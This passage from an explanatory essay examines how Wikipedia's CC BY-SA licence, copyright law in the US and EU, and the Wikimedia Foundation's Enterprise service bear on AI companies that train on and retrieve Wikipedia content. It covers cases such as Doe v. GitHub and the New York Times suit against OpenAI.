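The evidence on lost readers is unsettled. The publishers cite Microsoft's records of people clicking through less often from its chatbot, Copilot, than from ordinary Bing search, but the figures are redacted in the public version of their brief. They also cite the chief executive of Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, who said that by June 2025 OpenAI was scraping 1,500 pages for every visitor it sent back, compared with 18 for Google. If those pages include some scraped for training, the ratio doesn't measure retrieval alone. Sending few visitors also doesn't necessarily mean a chatbot has taken readers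 away, since some of its users would never have opened the article.

### Whether the parties had neglected retrieval

The Foundation told the court that neither party had explored in depth how retrieval disrupts the flow between authors and audiences. Rijo says that claim is open to question, and the filings support him on retrieval in general. OpenAI devoted about nine of the 26 pages in its memorandum to Browse. The publishers asked for judgment against Microsoft on grounding and opposed OpenAI's motion on Browse. Their complaint about diverted readers is close to the Foundation's.

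There is some basis for the claim, though. The publishers' motion does not seek a ruling against OpenAI on retrieval, because they consider that premature while a request for sanctions is pending. OpenAI's reply to the motion accused them of confusing training with browsing, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). More importantly, both sides argue mainly about lost revenue. The Foundation can speak for authors who charge nothing and whose licence requires credit. Neither a newspaper nor an AI company has much reason to explain that interest to the judge.

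### Why the Foundation defends news publishers

Wikipedia's rules don't let editors write from personal knowledge. A claim that someone might challenge needs a published source, and a subject normally gets no article unless independent publications have covered it in some depth. Much of that coverage comes from newspapers and magazines. In *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop*, Tarkowski and Valdelli (2026) call building an encyclopedia on the open web Wikipedia's "foundational loop" and say this foundation is now under pressure.

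In its post of 30 October, the Foundation warned that blanket fair use could produce "a more closed web" with too few secondary sources, according to The A.V. Club's *Wikipedia chooses the middle ground in New York Times and OpenAI lawsuit*. Publishers who lose readers to chatbots may put more articles behind paywalls, where volunteers cannot easily check them, or stop reporting. Stephen LaPorte, the Foundation's general counsel, said that a careless ruling "could threaten the sustainability of free knowledge".

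Smaller publishers have more to fear from a fall in visits than the *New York Times*, which passed 12 million subscribers in 2025, because they have no comparable subscription income. They are also often the only source for a Wikipedia article about a town council or a minor sports club. Bloomberg Government's *News Outlets’ Perplexity AI Suits Strike at Existential Threat* cites a TollBit finding that AI search engines send news sites and blogs roughly 96% less referral traffic. TollBit has an interest in that result because it runs a platform for licensing content to AI companies.

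Machine-written news would be a poor replacement for reporting. The publishers calculate that generating a million 500-word news-style articles would cost about $6,800 at OpenAI's prices, with no reporter involved. They point to Prism News, which runs 200 AI-generated publications with four employees. Wikipedia banned AI-generated content from its own pages earlier in 2026, but an editor who cites such a publication may bring AI-generated errors back in.

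## What the licence cannot secure, and what the Foundation asks for instead

Even if courts accept the Foundation's argument about retrieval, editors will get credit only for answers that repeat or closely follow an article. Some supporters of open licensing go further and think that a company that trains on Wikipedia should release the model under the same licence as the text.

### Whether a trained model must carry CC BY-SA

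A model is arguably adapted material, because it is Wikipedia's text in altered form. Training turns the articles into a file of numbers, from which users can still recover some of the original wording. On this view, a developer who posts that file for download is sharing an adaptation and must release it under CC BY-SA 4.0 or a compatible licence.

The usual answer is that the model file contains little or nothing that the editors own. A model may encode the pattern that "lighthouse" often appears near "keeper", but nobody holds copyright in that pattern. A model that contains no protected wording is therefore not adapted material. If training is fair use, the licence's exceptions clause also removes the share-alike condition, at least for the copying done in training.

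A company that publishes a model containing memorised Wikipedia passages may be distributing copies, and would have to defend that separately from the training. Creative Commons notes that the only way to tell whether a model has memorised something is to find output substantially similar to the original, so editors would have to prove their case passage by passage.

Courts disagree about whether a model contains the works it was trained on. On 4 November 2025 the High Court in London held in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that an image generator was not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it, because it did not store them. A week later a Munich court held in *GEMA v. OpenAI* that OpenAI's models did contain copies of German song lyrics, which users could retrieve with simple prompts.

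Even a stored passage might not trigger share-alike, because under CC BY-SA a purely technical change of format never creates adapted material. If a model holds a passage unaltered in an unusual format, the model's publisher might owe attribution but not share-alike. In a 2024 report, Szkalej and Senftleben, copyright scholars at the University of Amsterdam, concluded that either concept could support a share-alike claim over a model, but they expected significant problems with both.

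A win for the editors would also not affect the largest companies. OpenAI, for example, keeps its leading models on its own servers and sends out only their answers, so it does not share the models. Free-software programmers addressed the same gap with the GNU Affero licence, which requires a company that modifies a program to offer the source code to people who use it over a network. CC BY-SA has no such clause. The burden would therefore fall on developers who publish their models, and many advocates of open licensing want more developers to do that.

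Creative Commons advises cautious developers to put a model under the same licence if they trained it on share-alike material and share it publicly, though it warns that this probably goes further than the law requires.

The Foundation has been wary of applying share-alike to models since its 2020 comments, and in its 2026 brief it asks for share-alike to apply to retrieved answers instead, as Rijo reports.

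Objectors in the Wikimedia movement rely less on the licence's definition of adapted material than on the bargain behind it, in which volunteers work unpaid and reusers keep what they build from that work free for others to reuse. Tarkowski and Valdelli, who consulted members of the Wikimedia community for their white paper, call the relationship with AI companies "a broken social contract". The phrase fairly describes what many volunteers expected, but the licence can enforce that bargain only where copyright applies.

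### Doe v. GitHub

The closest test in an American court concerns computer code. Programmers publish software on GitHub, which Microsoft owns, often under open licences that require anyone who copies the code to keep the author's name and copyright notice. GitHub and OpenAI used public code from GitHub to train two code-writing tools, Copilot and Codex. In November 2022 anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI, and they later gave examples of Copilot reproducing their code almost word for word without the notices.

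The surviving complaint does not claim copyright infringement, so the case does not test whether a model is a derivative work or whether training is fair use. The programmers relied instead on section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids removing information such as an author's name from a copyrighted work. Such a claim would suit Wikipedia's editors because most courts do not require copyright registration first, and the Act provides damages of $2,500 to $25,000 per violation without proof of loss.

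Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Tigar dismisses DMCA claims for CMI in Doe 1 v. GitHub* (2024) reports that the trial judge, Jon Tigar, rejected the claim because the section covers only identical copies and the programmers had not plausibly alleged any. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal on 16 September 2026. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026), Judge Eric Miller accepted that the programmers faced enough risk of harm to sue. But he held that Copilot creates new works that never had notices, rather than removing notices from existing copies.

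By that reasoning, a chatbot that reproduces a Wikipedia passage from memory has not removed the credit. A chatbot that fetches the article and shows a passage without its title or licence comes closer to removing it, because it starts from an existing copy. The court did not decide whether companies violate the section during training, because the programmers had forfeited that "input" argument. Its ruling binds courts in California and other western states, but not Judge Stein in New York.

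EFF, which usually defends open licensing, welcomed the decision. In *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, Mullin (2026) describes the programmers' case as an attempt to expand a narrow provision into a new source of liability. A general right to credit would also burden people who quote or remix, including Wikipedia's own editors.

The appeal concerned only the DMCA claim, so two claims for breach of contract remain before Judge Tigar. If the programmers win those, they will have shown that an open licence can bind an AI company as a contract. That would only partly help Wikipedia's editors, because CC BY-SA has a clause that exempts fair use from its terms, unlike the MIT licence, one of the most common on GitHub.

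### The position in the European Union

In place of fair use, the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive has two exceptions for text and data mining:

- **Article 3** lets research organisations and cultural institutions, such as universities and libraries, copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them for scientific research. Owners cannot opt out.
- **Article 4** lets anyone do the same for any purpose, commercial training included, unless the owner has expressly reserved the right. For works online, the owner should do this in a machine-readable form.

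Creative Commons' *Copyright and Generative AI Issue Brief* (2026) treats AI training as a form of text and data mining, but notes continuing debate over the scope of the exceptions, the opt-out and lawful access. The EU's AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting opt-outs.

CC BY-SA almost certainly does not count as an opt-out. Its text does not reserve the right to mine, and section 8(a) forbids reading it as a limit on uses that the law already allows. Even an explicit opt-out may not be enough if only people can read it. In December 2025 a Hamburg appeals court ruled against a photographer who relied on a stock-photo site's ban on automated use. The ban was in ordinary English, and the court was not persuaded that software could have acted on it in 2021, when the copying took place.

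A developer in the EU can therefore usually train on Wikipedia without meeting the licence's conditions, much as the Foundation thinks developers can in the United States. The exceptions cover copying for analysis but not publishing the text afterwards. The Munich court refused to apply them to the lyrics it found inside OpenAI's models. If other courts follow that ruling, a company that publishes a model containing memorised passages from Wikipedia will need the licence for those passages.

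Opting Wikipedia out of AI training would be awkward because the editors hold the right to opt out, while the Foundation controls the site's robots.txt file. Training would also remain lawful after an opt-out, because the licence itself permits copying and sets conditions only on sharing.

### What the Foundation asked for in November 2025

On 10 November 2025 the Foundation published a post asking AI developers to credit Wikipedia and support it financially by using Wikimedia Enterprise, the Foundation's paid data service. Techdirt's *Wikipedia Grapples With New Challenges From AI* quotes the Foundation's reasoning for the request for credit. People who see where an answer comes from can visit the source and take part in it, and with fewer visits Wikipedia may attract fewer volunteers and donors.

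The licence supports only some of this.

| Request | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Credit for wording that a chatbot copies from an article | The licence, unless fair use or another exception covers the answer |
| Credit for facts in new wording | Persuasion |
| Credit for text used in training | Persuasion, unless the company publishes the text in a dataset or a model |
| Encouraging users to visit Wikipedia and edit it | Persuasion |
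| Using Enterprise for bulk access, and paying for it | The Foundation's control of its servers, and a contract if the company signs one |

The Foundation asks for a visible link whenever an answer draws on Wikipedia's articles. This request would help Wikipedia most, but it has little legal support because many answers contain only facts, which copyright does not protect. Creative Commons recommends similar credit as good practice, with a link to the dataset when material is used for training and a link beside the answer when material is retrieved to produce it.

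A contract can secure more than the licence because a company could promise to link to Wikipedia even when it takes only facts, whether or not copyright protects them. Wright (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation Tries to Save Itself From Oblivion by Brokering AI Copyright*, gives the example of *The Atlantic*, which has had an agreement with OpenAI since May 2024 under which ChatGPT is supposed to link to the magazine when it cites an article. But *The Atlantic* could offer OpenAI permission to use its archive, while the Foundation has no permission to sell and can offer only a better service.

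### What paying for access buys

The Foundation lets anyone download complete copies of Wikipedia for free. Google was among Enterprise's first customers in 2022, and in January 2026 the Foundation announced that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity had also signed up. Wright describes these companies as paying to use Wikipedia's content for training, but they already had permission for that and are paying to have the content delivered.

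*AI Giants Share Wikipedia's Costs*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a service that includes snapshots of the content, high-volume requests, a real-time stream of changes and technical support. The service is worth most to companies that use retrieval, because a chatbot answering questions about yesterday's election needs the latest version of the article. A developer that trains a new model a few times a year can manage with the free downloads.

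The Foundation's leverage comes from controlling its servers. The licence lets a company copy the text, but gives it no right to fetch pages from those servers as fast as it likes. The *Terms of Use* prohibit disruptive automated access, and the Foundation can slow or block a bot. In April 2025 the Foundation reported that bots accounted for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of its most expensive traffic. Bots read many obscure pages, which the Foundation has to serve from its central data centres, while popular pages are cheaper to serve because it keeps copies of them closer to readers.

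That leverage is limited, since a company the Foundation blocks can still use the free downloads or a copy on another website. Techdirt considers it futile to try to stop companies from using Wikipedia, and argues that they should pay out of self-interest because their models need new human writing. But each company would benefit just as much if its competitors paid instead, so self-interest alone may not raise much. In the year to June 2024, before the deals it announced in 2026, the Foundation earned about $3.4 million from Enterprise, less than 2% of its revenue.

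### Why Wikipedia does not adopt a stricter licence

Wikipedia could not easily make its licence more restrictive even if its editors wanted to. Share-alike binds them too, because each new version of an article adapts the previous one and must carry the same or a compatible licence. Wikipedia could move away from the GNU Free Documentation License in 2009 only because the Free Software Foundation had published a new version of that licence allowing the change. A ban on AI training would similarly depend on Creative Commons writing one into a future version of CC BY-SA, and everything already on Wikipedia would remain available on the old terms.

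Creative Commons has decided against this for now. Its *Update on CC Signals*, from April 2026, explains that the organisation deliberately limited its licences to copyright and does not let people add restrictions that go further. Reusers can then rely on the standard terms without checking each work for extra conditions. The organisation also found that some of its supporters regard any tool for controlling AI uses outside copyright as "a betrayal", while others think such tools are essential.

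A stricter copyright licence would also fail if the law lets a company train without permission, because the company could ignore a ban on commercial use as easily as it can ignore share-alike. ERCIM News, a European computing research magazine, makes this point about fair use and gives the example of IBM, whose researchers used more than a million Creative Commons photographs from Flickr in 2019. The stricter licence would still restrict people who do need permission. Creative Commons warns that a restrictive licence may block translations the author would have welcomed and still not stop AI training.

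The Foundation has its own reasons to keep the text open. It told Judge Stein that language models help its work, for example by finding personal information that someone has posted illegally. Restrictions could also favour the largest AI companies, which can afford lawyers and licence fees, over universities and small developers. Creative Commons' *Guidance on Using CC Licenses in an AI Ecosystem*, published in September 2026, still encourages people to share openly, but says that licensing alone cannot solve the problems AI has created.

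### Taking without giving back

Critics reply that the companies with the most money and computing power benefit most from openness. Tarkowski and Valdelli call this the "Paradox of Open". They argue that when power is very unequal, open sharing can let companies extract value from the commons without benefiting its contributors. They fear that Wikipedia will become a "dark commons" that AI products rely on but their users never see.

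Tarkowski and Valdelli compare this with Wikipedia's older relationship with Google. Google used the articles to improve its search results and sent back readers, some of whom became editors or donors. It also gave the Foundation more than $10 million before it became an Enterprise customer, but no agreement obliged it to keep sending readers or money. Between 2022 and 2025, search engines' share of Wikipedia's human traffic fell from 48% to 36%, and visits from Google fell by 22%. They attribute nearly all of Wikipedia's loss of human readers in that period to Google. This supports their point about dependence, but it is weak evidence against companies such as OpenAI. A fall in visits also does not by itself show how many editors or donors Wikipedia has lost.

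They want to keep Wikipedia open. They also want the movement to negotiate rules on credit and reciprocity with AI companies and help build publicly funded AI systems, so that by 2030 Wikimedia is itself one of the main places where people get answers. They regard Enterprise as a step in this direction. The plan would give Wikimedia bargaining power, but it would need far more money than Enterprise has brought in so far, and readers would have to choose Wikimedia's tools over ChatGPT and Google.

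Creative Commons first tried a voluntary approach, CC Signals, which would let creators tell AI developers what they expect in return for using a work. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the June 2025 draft let creators ask for credit, for financial or in-kind support for themselves or the wider community, or for their work to be used only in open-source models. By April 2026 Creative Commons had accepted its community's objection that signals without enforcement "do not meaningfully shift power". It is now redesigning the project, and says conditional access is sometimes better than none.

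Szkalej and Senftleben describe a way to enforce reciprocity in Europe. Copyright owners would opt out of the mining exception and then offer developers a training licence that requires them to pass share-alike terms on by contract to everyone who receives the model or uses it to generate text. Unlike CC BY-SA, this licence could bind companies that never publish their models. But it would not cover research under Article 3 or training in countries where the law allows it and gives owners no opt-out. Developers could also decline the new licence for Wikipedia, because its text already carries one that permits copying.

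A levy would avoid these difficulties. Paul Keller of the think tank Open Future, whose 2025 paper Tarkowski and Valdelli cite, proposes that companies selling generative AI services pay into a fund for the people and institutions that produce public information. Nobody would have to prove that a model contains a particular editor's sentence. But legislators would have to create the levy, and someone would have to decide how much should go to Wikipedia, whose authors never asked to be paid.
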